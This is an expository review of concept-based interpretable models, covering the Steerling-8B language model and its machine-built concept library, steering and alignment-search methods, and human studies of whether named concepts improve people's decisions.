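The model keeps a fraction 1 − H(p) of the picture-specific part, where H(p) is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability p. It keeps 71% at p = 0.95 and none at p = 0.5. Concept predictions were less certain for noisy photographs, so the model tends to keep less of the misleading picture-specific part. Training also drops picture-specific parts at random and penalises errors in an answer computed only from the shared vectors and the true labels.

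With corrections, MixCEM did better than the concept embedding model on noisy pictures, by up to about 48% on animals with nine of the 85 concepts. It met the minimum standard on most datasets, but fell short on everyday photographs and briefly on faces, where the concept labels were unreliable. Before corrections, both models did poorly on noisy pictures. On birds with an incomplete concept set, both were about 74% accurate on clean photographs, but with 5% of pixels corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7% and the concept embedding model's to 24.1%.

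When concepts were missing, corrections didn't always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean pictures. The design also relies on unfamiliar pictures producing uncertain scores, so a confident mistake would leave most of the misleading information in place. If noise also hides a concept from the person making corrections, they can't correct it.

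## Can named concepts be built into a large language model?

The bird model has 112 concepts and 200 possible answers. A language model instead predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and almost any token can be the right answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses among 100,281 tokens. The concepts behind those choices range from ranked-choice ballot counting to sarcasm, and nobody has a complete list of them.

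Labels are also scarce. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point to human-labelled collections of beer and hotel reviews, which suit controlled tests but cover few concepts. The model of Madsen and colleagues was trained on about 11 billion short passages, which would take one person about 350 years to label at one per second without a break.

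Missing concepts also do more harm in text. Suppose a strict bottleneck has the concept "French cities" but nothing finer. The model can predict that the next word is probably Paris, Lyon or Marseille, but it will rank the three in the same order whenever its other concepts have the same values. Designers of concept-based language models therefore tend to add a side channel of unlabelled units.

Earlier work dealt with smaller versions of the problem. The Backpack language model of Hewitt and colleagues (2023) had 170 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and gave each word several vectors for different senses, but the vectors had no names. Ismail and colleagues added a concept layer to models of proteins with up to 3 billion parameters, where the "words" are amino acids. For ordinary text, Sun and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to list concepts for particular datasets, such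 as world, sport, business and technology for news stories. Such a list is enough for sorting news, but a model that must also write code or explain a proof needs a broader one.

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, and then another 150 billion in a second stage called mid-training. Unlike most language models, which write one token at a time from left to right, Steerling-8B fills in blanked-out tokens in any order within blocks of 64.

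### A concept library made by machines

Madsen and colleagues built the concept list with a system they call Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. They then used Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, to give each chunk 10 to 15 tags. A passage about finding rare Pokémon, for example, got tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them nearly synonymous.

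The researchers then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" could end up together. Mistral-Small rated how well the tags in each cluster fitted together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 with low ratings. The same model named and described the rest, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. Most of the 33,732 labels describe content, but about 80 describe tone and a few dozen mark references to demographic groups. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%, which reflects the mix of documents.

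Finally, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller network on 2.3 million chunks to recognise these concepts, and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

Mistral-Small also rated the labels on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the labels from the smaller network 2.94, which is close to "moderately present". The paper counts any score of 2 or more as a success, which gives success rates well above 90%, but a 2 means only a tangential connection. Mistral-Small had also written the tags and the names, so its ratings may have repeated its own mistakes. People who rated small samples of chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is some reassurance.

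### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that were unusually common in the passages labelled with each concept. They ranked each word w by its lift for a concept c:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that is 20 times as common in those passages as in the whole collection has a lift of 20.

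Nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts, and tried to name what the words in each list had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their 303 responses, and called the list borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

The raters agreed moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. This means that differences between concepts explained about 43% of the variance in ratings, and disagreement between raters and other noise explained the rest. All three raters agreed on whether the words were coherent for 53% of the concepts, compared with about 26% if they had answered at random with the same overall share of "coherent" answers.

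In a second round, eight people rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from. Some of the names belonged to other, similar concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

The names from Atlas did better than the human ones, perhaps partly because Mistral-Small was given the tags in each cluster while people had only the word lists. This is good evidence that the naming step usually works. However, the second round covered 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library, and some technical concepts need expertise that the raters may not have had.

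The study also tested the library, not the language model. It compared names with words from labelled passages, so the result would have been the same even if Steerling-8B had never been trained. The study did not test whether the model's "personal finance" unit responds to personal finance.

### An output score as an exact sum

Before it predicts a token, Steerling-8B has a representation h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a vector W_y for each token y to get that token's output score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

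h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, adds up one learned vector for each named concept, multiplied by its concept score between 0 and 1. The unknown part, û, does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the output score splits in the same way:

output score for y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the model has to complete "She took her money to the …" with either "bank" or "beach". The table shows made-up contributions to each word's output score. The first entry, for example, could come from a concept score of 0.9 and a vector whose product with W_bank is 4.

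| Part | "bank" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: personal finance | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Known: seaside holidays | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Output score | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If these were the only two tokens, "bank" would have a probability of 95%. Removing the contribution of "personal finance" changes the output scores to 1.4 and 2.9, and the probability of "bank" drops to 18%. This effect can be calculated directly from the sum, without estimation. After mid-training, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a person can list them all.

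The three parts always add up to exactly h, even if the concept vectors are random, because the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û. The exact sum therefore shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that "personal finance" is the right name for the first row. Madsen and colleagues accept this and give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to each output score is still correct, although its description is incomplete.

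### Keeping the known and unknown parts apart

Training has to make the model put the right information in each part. Besides the usual loss for predicting tokens, Steerling-8B has three others.

The concept loss compares concept scores with the Atlas labels. These labels apply to whole chunks, so the model combines its scores for a concept at the blanked-out tokens t into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

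P(concept in chunk) = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. But 75 tokens that each score 0.01 give 0.53, so this loss doesn't force the model to find the words that express the concept. The loss also counts a concept as absent if Atlas failed to label it.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what the labelled concepts leave out, which is h minus the vectors of the concepts that Atlas assigned to the chunk. The closer the match, the less of h is left for the residual.

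The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating the known part, by penalising the covariance between them:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(m − 1))

Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown parts for m tokens, with their averages subtracted, and d is 4,096. The loss is zero if no component of one part is correlated with any component of the other. It adjusts only the unknown units, so it never removes unwanted information from a named concept.

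The token-prediction loss can cause leakage, as the main loss can in other concept models. To counter this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the Atlas labels, always at first and half the time later in pretraining. They phased out the labels in mid-training because a model in use has only its own predictions. In a test on a smaller model, phasing them out earlier, during pretraining, left accuracy unchanged but made the words each concept promoted fit its name much less well.

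### The cost in accuracy

Madsen and colleagues tested whether a concept layer worsens prediction more as models grow. They trained ordinary left-to-right models and models that fill in blocks, with and without the layer, at sizes up to about 5 billion parameters. For left-to-right models, ten times the computation cut the prediction loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For block-filling models, the figures were 11% and 15%.

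The layer has a fixed size, so it makes up 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues think this makes the smallest concept models unusually bad and the improvement look steeper. The steeper improvement therefore doesn't mean that concepts help large models learn faster. The results suggest that the disadvantage of using concepts doesn't grow with scale, though the range is narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" implies. The listed compute for the small concept models varies by a factor of 31, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them.

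A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the right token about 10% less probability than predicted, on average. The paper doesn't include an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, so any estimate of the concept layer's effect on loss at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

The comparison with other organisations' models is less direct. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

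| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B's base result is respectable, given that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, but it falls further behind after instruction training. Neither column isolates the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in data and design. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had causes other than the concepts. Late in pretraining, for example, the researchers blanked out too much of each text, and scores on a broad knowledge test fell until mid-training reversed the change. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a concept layer would reduce the performance of a leading model of late 2026.

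### How much runs through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to an output score:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

This share was 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction training. It counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it is only an upper limit on the share that comes from named ones. Most of it could come from the 101,196 concepts without labels.

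The formula also ignores signs. If the known part adds 10 to an output score, the unknown part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 2, the concepts' share comes out as 20/22, or 91%, even though the known and unknown parts cancel out and the residual equals the whole output score.

A more direct test is to remove the residual. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In a smaller model trained without a residual, accuracy at choosing the most sensible continuation of a text fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The two results are compatible because Steerling-8B was trained with a residual but learned to rely on it less. Neither result shows what happens without the *unknown* concepts, which matters to anyone who wants an explanation made entirely of named concepts.

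### What the disentanglement figures show

The paper reports that larger models have more disentangled representations, in the sense that the independence loss falls as models grow. The table shows this loss and two other measures for Steerling-8B after each stage of training.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
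| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Fit between concepts and the words they promote (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The independence loss compares the sum of all the named concepts with the sum of all the unnamed ones. It doesn't compare named concepts with each other, such as "personal finance" with "seaside holidays", so it can't detect one leaking into another. It also doesn't measure what a single unit holds beyond its own concept, which a test of minimality would require. Between the two sums, it detects only correlation, not other kinds of dependence.

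The loss values are also hard to interpret. Doubling the numbers in both parts multiplies the loss by 16 without changing any correlation. The loss rises to 2.863 after instruction training, which suggests more overlap between known and unknown concepts. The paper draws the same conclusion but also calls the change a decrease.

Two forecasts for this measure lead to opposite conclusions about Steerling-8B. A curve based only on computation predicted 2.16 after mid-training, so the actual 1.55 looks better than expected, and the paper emphasises this result. A second curve, based on parameter and training-token counts, fitted the small models better and predicted 0.62. By that standard, the large model is much less disentangled than expected.

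A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any one chunk. In the test of the Atlas labelling network, chunks had about eight concepts each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same score of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts. This is strong evidence that the concept scores predict the labels, but not that they depend on the right words or carry no other information.

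For the last measure, Mistral-Small rates how well a concept's name matches the tokens that its vector promotes most. A score of 3.8 is close to "mostly represent the concept". This tests a concept's effect on the output rather than what activates it. No loss directly rewarded this match during pretraining, which makes the score of 3.73 more impressive. Mid-training added a loss that trained concepts to promote their typical words, so the later scores are less independent evidence.

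### Steering by concept

If a model uses a concept's vector, adding more of that vector should make the model write about the concept. Madsen and colleagues call this steering. They added the vector to the representations in earlier layers and had Mistral-Small rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality.

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts didn't work as controls, even though their vectors were part of the final sum. They never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. Training had not included such additions, so the earlier layers didn't pass them on to the concept layer.

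Mid-training included four short phases in which the model learned to respond to added vectors.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either is low. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text, and its combined score only matched that of naming the concept in the earlier model's prompt.

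In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's concepts could correct its medical mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom faced a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and it detected 51 of the hazards. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. In the cases written by physicians, the best of their main settings corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts in the same way corrected 26 missed hazards and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant.

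This looks like a clear failure of the named concepts, but the model could barely do the task to begin with. It raised an alarm for 35% of the hazards and for 30% of the harmless cases. If its answers to the physicians' cases had been random, with alarms 36% of the time, a fresh set of answers would have "corrected" about 31 of the 85 misses and spoiled about 30 of the 47 correct answers. The results for random concepts are close to that. The best setting also worked by switching the hazard concepts *off*, which is hardly how a doctor would expect to correct a missed danger. The test shows that named concepts couldn't rescue a model that was nearly guessing, and leaves open whether they would help a competent one. (Basu and colleagues also describe the concept library as medical, though only 8% of it is.)

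### Finding directions in a finished model

Building concepts into a language model requires choosing them before training. Alternatively, researchers can use labelled examples to find the direction in a trained model's representations that corresponds to a concept. The simplest method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of units fitted to those examples. A probe can show that the representations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

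Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for directions that the model's output depends on. It runs the model on two inputs, copies part of one representation into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it should. The search leaves the model as it is and learns only *which* part to copy. If the rows of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new representation is

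h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

This replaces the base input's values along those directions with the source input's values and keeps everything else. Training adjusts R until the copied values produce the desired answers.

Suppose two neurons together represent a city's continent and language, and both properties have the value 1 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo. The first neuron holds continent plus language, and the second holds language minus continent, so Paris is (2, 0) and Tokyo is (−2, 0). Copying the first neuron's value from Tokyo to Paris changes both properties, and copying the second neuron's value changes neither. The search can instead find the direction (1, −1)/√2. Copying Tokyo's value along this direction into Paris gives (0, 2), which represents a city in Asia where people speak French.

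*RAVEL*, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a method can make such isolated changes in a real language model. It uses entities such as cities, people and physical objects, each with several attributes. After an intervention on the continent of Paris, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still give French as the language spoken there. The main score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. Copying the whole representation would ideally score 100% on the first measure and near 0% on the second, and copying nothing would do the reverse. Both would average about 50%, so a useful method has to score clearly higher than that.

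Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search that also trains on examples in which the other attributes must stay the same. It outperformed sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, and methods that select individual neurons. This result fits the example above, where no single neuron isolates the continent.

The test comes closer to measuring interventional robustness than the measures for Steerling-8B do, because it forces one attribute to change and checks whether the others stay the same. But it checks only the attributes on its list, and some attributes depend on each other in the world. If somebody moved Paris to Japan, its continent would change too, so a model may lose points for sensibly updating both. A successful swap also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues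 showed in 2023 that a search can find directions that work by activating an otherwise dormant pathway.

Later comparisons also favoured methods that use labels. AxBench (2025) tested methods for detecting and steering concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. The difference between the average representations of texts with and without a concept was among the best detectors. Prompting was best for steering, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) found that distributed alignment search was best at locating the variables a model uses in its computations, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Feldhus and Kopf cite another study in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

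Basu and colleagues' medical test included a similar comparison on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding a direction found from labelled cases corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Changing sparse autoencoder features had no effect. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder's 16,384 features on only about 63,000 tokens, so it was a weak baseline.

Their linear probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, although the model missed more than half of the hazards. They conclude that the model has far more knowledge than its answers show. The data may exaggerate this gap, because physicians wrote 92% of the hazard cases, while 73% of the harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

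Labelled methods have an advantage in these tests because the researchers name the concept in advance and score each method on finding it. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but their features still need names, and automatic naming is unreliable. Feldhus and Kopf report that in an early attempt to describe all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting their neuron's activity.

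Finding a direction after training requires labels for only one concept, and people can add another whenever they need it. Steerling-8B's advantage is that it computes its output from its directions, so they can't be artifacts of a search. Its steering tests measure whether the chosen concept appears and whether the text reads well. RAVEL also tests whether other concepts stay the same, but Steerling-8B's tests don't. With 33,732 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, most can't be perpendicular to all the others, so strengthening one concept is likely to strengthen or weaken some others too.

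## Do named concepts help the people who use them?

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring models rather than people. Studies with people have tested four things: whether they can tell what a unit does, whether they can predict the model's answer from its concepts, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether their trust in it matches its reliability. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, a doctor could understand every concept in a skin-cancer model and still diagnose no more accurately with its help.

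### Working out what a unit does

Researchers can test whether people understand a unit by letting them control it. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a slider for each unit of a model that draws pictures, and asked them to move the sliders until the picture nearly matched a target. Someone who knows that one slider sets the size and another the height can do this in a few moves, while someone who doesn't has to try the sliders one by one and see whether the match improves. In Marconato and colleagues' name transfer game, people instead change the input and watch the units.

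The researchers compared three models on drawings of simple shapes and on graphs that combine a line and a wave. One model had a unit for each true factor. The others were a plain autoencoder, trained only to compress and rebuild pictures, and a variational autoencoder. Fifteen online workers did the slider task for each kind of picture.

| Model | Shapes: DCI modularity | Shapes: targets matched | Graphs: DCI modularity | Graphs: targets matched |
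|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| One unit per true factor | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

People did better with the models that had higher modularity scores. Three models are too few to validate the score, but the result is rare evidence that the score tracks something people can use.

A simpler test gave misleading results. Other workers saw a picture and judged whether one unit's value was low, medium or high, using example pictures for each level. On the graphs, they were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and only 65% for the model with the true factors. Participants who thought aloud said they just matched pictures by eye. The true factors also included the wave's phase, which looks the same at its lowest and highest values.

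The researchers then tried handwritten digits. One model had a unit trained with labels to control which digit to draw, and its other units learned the style of the writing without labels. With the digit unit and five style units, workers matched 73% of the targets, compared with 38% for a plain autoencoder with five units in total. With larger versions of both models, the figures were 71% and 35%. The analysis left out anyone who failed on all seven targets. This kept 88% of the workers who tried the larger labelled model but only 42% of those who tried the larger autoencoder, so the real gap is probably wider. However, choosing the right digit removes much of the mismatch in one click, and other labelled concepts may not be as useful.

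Ten students did the same task while thinking aloud, and were free to name the units. In the smaller labelled model, their names for the digit unit were "number", "digit" (twice) and "class". They largely agreed on one unlabelled unit, calling it "rotation", "rotate" or "skew", but they called another "up", "widthish" and "paint white". One student could tell what some units did but knew no agreed word for it. People can therefore learn to use a unit without being able to name it. The study of Steerling-8B's concept library tested only names, so it would not detect this.

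### Predicting the model from its concepts

Named concepts should help people predict a model's answer, but only if those people can recognise the concepts in the input. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with 125 online workers in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Their explanations were weighted sums of concepts, like those in a concept bottleneck model with a linear task predictor, but the researchers fitted them to an ordinary scene classifier that was already trained.

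Each worker saw ten photographs and ticked the concepts present in each. The interface used these ticks to compute a score for each of four kinds of scene, and the worker then said which kind of scene the model had chosen. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each kind of scene.

| What people saw | Present concepts they recognised | Correct predictions of the model | Median time per photograph |
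|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

In the concept groups, a worker's prediction was the scene that scored highest given the concepts they ticked. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the model's answer, so a worker who made no mistakes would have scored 100%. The explanations failed because people misjudged what was in the pictures. The concept groups did little better than people who saw only examples, and took longer.

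When the workers could choose explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and saw how many of the model's answers each explanation accounted for, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. Only 6% chose 64, which is still fewer than the 112 concepts in the standard bird model.

Concepts can also be hard for models to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of an image network and found a median normalised average precision of 2.3% for bird concepts, compared with 65.9% for species. This fits the evidence that bird models infer features from the species. But this measure is calculated as if every concept appeared in only one photograph in 200, like a species. At that rate, a detector that finds 80% of the birds with white throats and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a precision of only 4%. If 30% of the birds had white throats, its precision would be 77%. The 2.3% is therefore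 fair for comparing concepts with species, but it greatly understates how reliable the concept predictions are in practice.

Concepts without names can be worse than no explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people which of five attributes a model used to tell two invented animals apart. They analysed answers from 192 of the 240 participants. People who saw a grid of pictures sorted by the model's output were right 80.8% of the time, while those who saw automatically discovered concepts, displayed as highlighted regions, were right 32.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A highlight that covers the whole animal doesn't reveal whether its colour, its shape or the position of its legs matters. A name would remove that ambiguity, but it might not have helped here, because these concepts were only weakly correlated with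 the model's output.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, is the largest test of whether these models improve decisions, with 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether a bird was a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were partly subjective. The sparrow concepts, such as "striped chest", were easier to check, and all of them were visible in every photograph used.

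Each person judged ten items and got no feedback. The researchers assigned people to four conditions: no help, the model's answer only, the answer with six concepts marked as detected or not, or the same display with concepts that people could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. The model was right on eight of the ten items. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Task | No help | Answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
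|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

On emails, people did significantly better with each of the three kinds of help than with none (p = .043 for the answer only, p < .001 for concepts shown and p = .002 for editable concepts), but the three did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, people did significantly better than with no help when they saw concepts (p = .016) or could edit them (p = .005), but not when they saw only the answer (p = .512).

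The apparent advantage of concepts over the bare answer on sparrows wasn't significant either, with p = 1 for concepts shown and .637 for editable concepts. These values are corrected for six comparisons, and without the correction the second would be about .11. The study therefore doesn't show that offering concepts improves on the bare answer, but it doesn't rule out an advantage of a few percentage points.

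The sparrow study also excluded 209 of its 551 recruits, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of those 196, 130 were in the group without help and only nine were in the group with editable concepts. If the checks removed careless people, those left in the group without help were unusually careful, which would make the model look less helpful than it was. After the first 400 recruits, the researchers stopped assigning people fully at random and filled up the groups that were short. Analysing only the first 400 gave the same results.

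### The people who edited

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). The rest mostly edited sensibly. On sparrows, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Edits were associated with better decisions only on sparrows. People were right on 88% of the birds for which they edited at least one concept and 79% of the others (p < .001). On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, accuracy with editable concepts on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%. The improvement over showing only the answer then just reached significance (p = .049).

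That comparison has a self-selection problem. If the whole group was right 83% of the time and the editors 86%, the 30 people who never edited were right about 77% of the time. Perhaps they did worse because they didn't edit, or perhaps people who bother to edit also look more carefully at the bird. The answer-only group must have included careless people too, but they had nothing to edit, so nobody could identify and exclude them.

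Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the improvement, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because excluding non-editors from the email analysis brought no comparable improvement. But their supplementary results show a smaller shift in the same direction. Compared with no help, access to editable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct email decision by 1.65 for the whole group and by 2.04 for the editors. Editing an email's concepts didn't make people more accurate on that email, so at least some of this shift probably reflects who the editors were.

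The comparison between individual birds is somewhat better evidence, because the analysis accounted for differences in people's accuracy and in the difficulty of each bird. But people may look more closely at the birds whose concepts they edit. A study could avoid both problems by requiring a randomly chosen group to check every concept.

### Dermatologists and card players

Doctors have knowledge that online workers lack, but so far they have gained little from named concepts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. The dermatologists saw only the model's diagnosis in one phase, while in the other they also saw the concepts behind it, in words and as marked regions.

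The doctors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013), or about one more correct image for every two doctors. Thirty-four doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The phase with concepts came second and used the same images, so some of the gain may come from seeing each image twice.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) let people edit concepts with sliders. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each labelled ten images as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on seven of the ten. The seven participants who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. No one labelled images without the model, so the study can't show how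 much of this accuracy came from the participants' own skill.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. They were split into eight groups of 13, half with an accurate model and half with a less accurate one. Concepts such as the total value of the player's cards raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one. Across both models, a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, gave p = .042. A two-sided test would have given about .08. Being able to edit the concepts brought no significant further gain.

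Simulated corrections had suggested that editing would help more than it did. In both studies, people's edits usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's answers. The only clear improvement was for the less accurate Blackjack model. This was partly because people weren't always correcting mistakes. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the dermatology group's 93 edits as adjustments, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same concept several times, which people may do to find out how the model reacts. The model's answer partway through this exploration isn't the one the doctor will use. Simulations have also shown that corrections can make an answer worse.

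### Trusting the model the right amount

People should accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, so more trust isn't always better. When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one chooses the right one, so people's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong directly measures how often they reject its wrong answers.

Two studies by Bogani and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's concepts helps people more than seeing only its answer. The clearest sign that it does came from emails the model got wrong, where people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = .047). They found no such effect on sparrows, where help made a significant difference only when the model was right, with accuracy at 74% without help, 85% with the answer only and about 90% with concepts.

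Mistaken concepts can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, each wrongly detected concept multiplied the odds that people accepted a correct answer by 0.72 when they could only see the concepts, and by 1.21 when they could edit them. Neither effect was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p = .042). Being able to correct a wrong concept may stop people from dismissing the whole model because of it.

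Questionnaire results are less consistent. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) report that dermatologists trusted a model more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when its output was explained with concepts. Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference in overall trust between the three kinds of help. But on one of their eight questions, people who had edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice. Their median ratings on a seven-point scale were 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 among people who saw only the answer.

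The drop is small, but it appeared in both studies. The model was right on 80% of the items, while people without help were right on 76% of the emails and 73% of the sparrows, so the model could outperform a novice. Editors may have noticed the model's mistaken concepts and underrated its answers.

How a model presents its concepts may also matter. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) proposes a score that is high only if a model answers accurately, uses few concepts for each picture, and is right about the ones it uses. In the paper's human study, this score matched people's trust better than accuracy or any other component did alone.

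Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. The dermatology group agreed with it on 82% of the images for which they made no edits. The model was right on only 70% of all the images, so the researchers concluded that people who don't edit trust it too much. On images with edits, the group initially agreed with the model 66% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that editing helps people judge the model's reliability.

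But these percentages match counts of images (72 of 88 and 21 of 32), not of doctors. A doctor who already disagrees with the model has more reason to edit, so the disagreement may have caused the editing. The model may also have been right more often on the images that nobody edited, in which case 70% would be the wrong baseline.

### When concepts helped

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people edit them. The sparrow study fits this description better than the email study. People chose the highest confidence rating for 25% of their email decisions but only 12% of their sparrow decisions. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts and initially agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels and 74% of the email labels.

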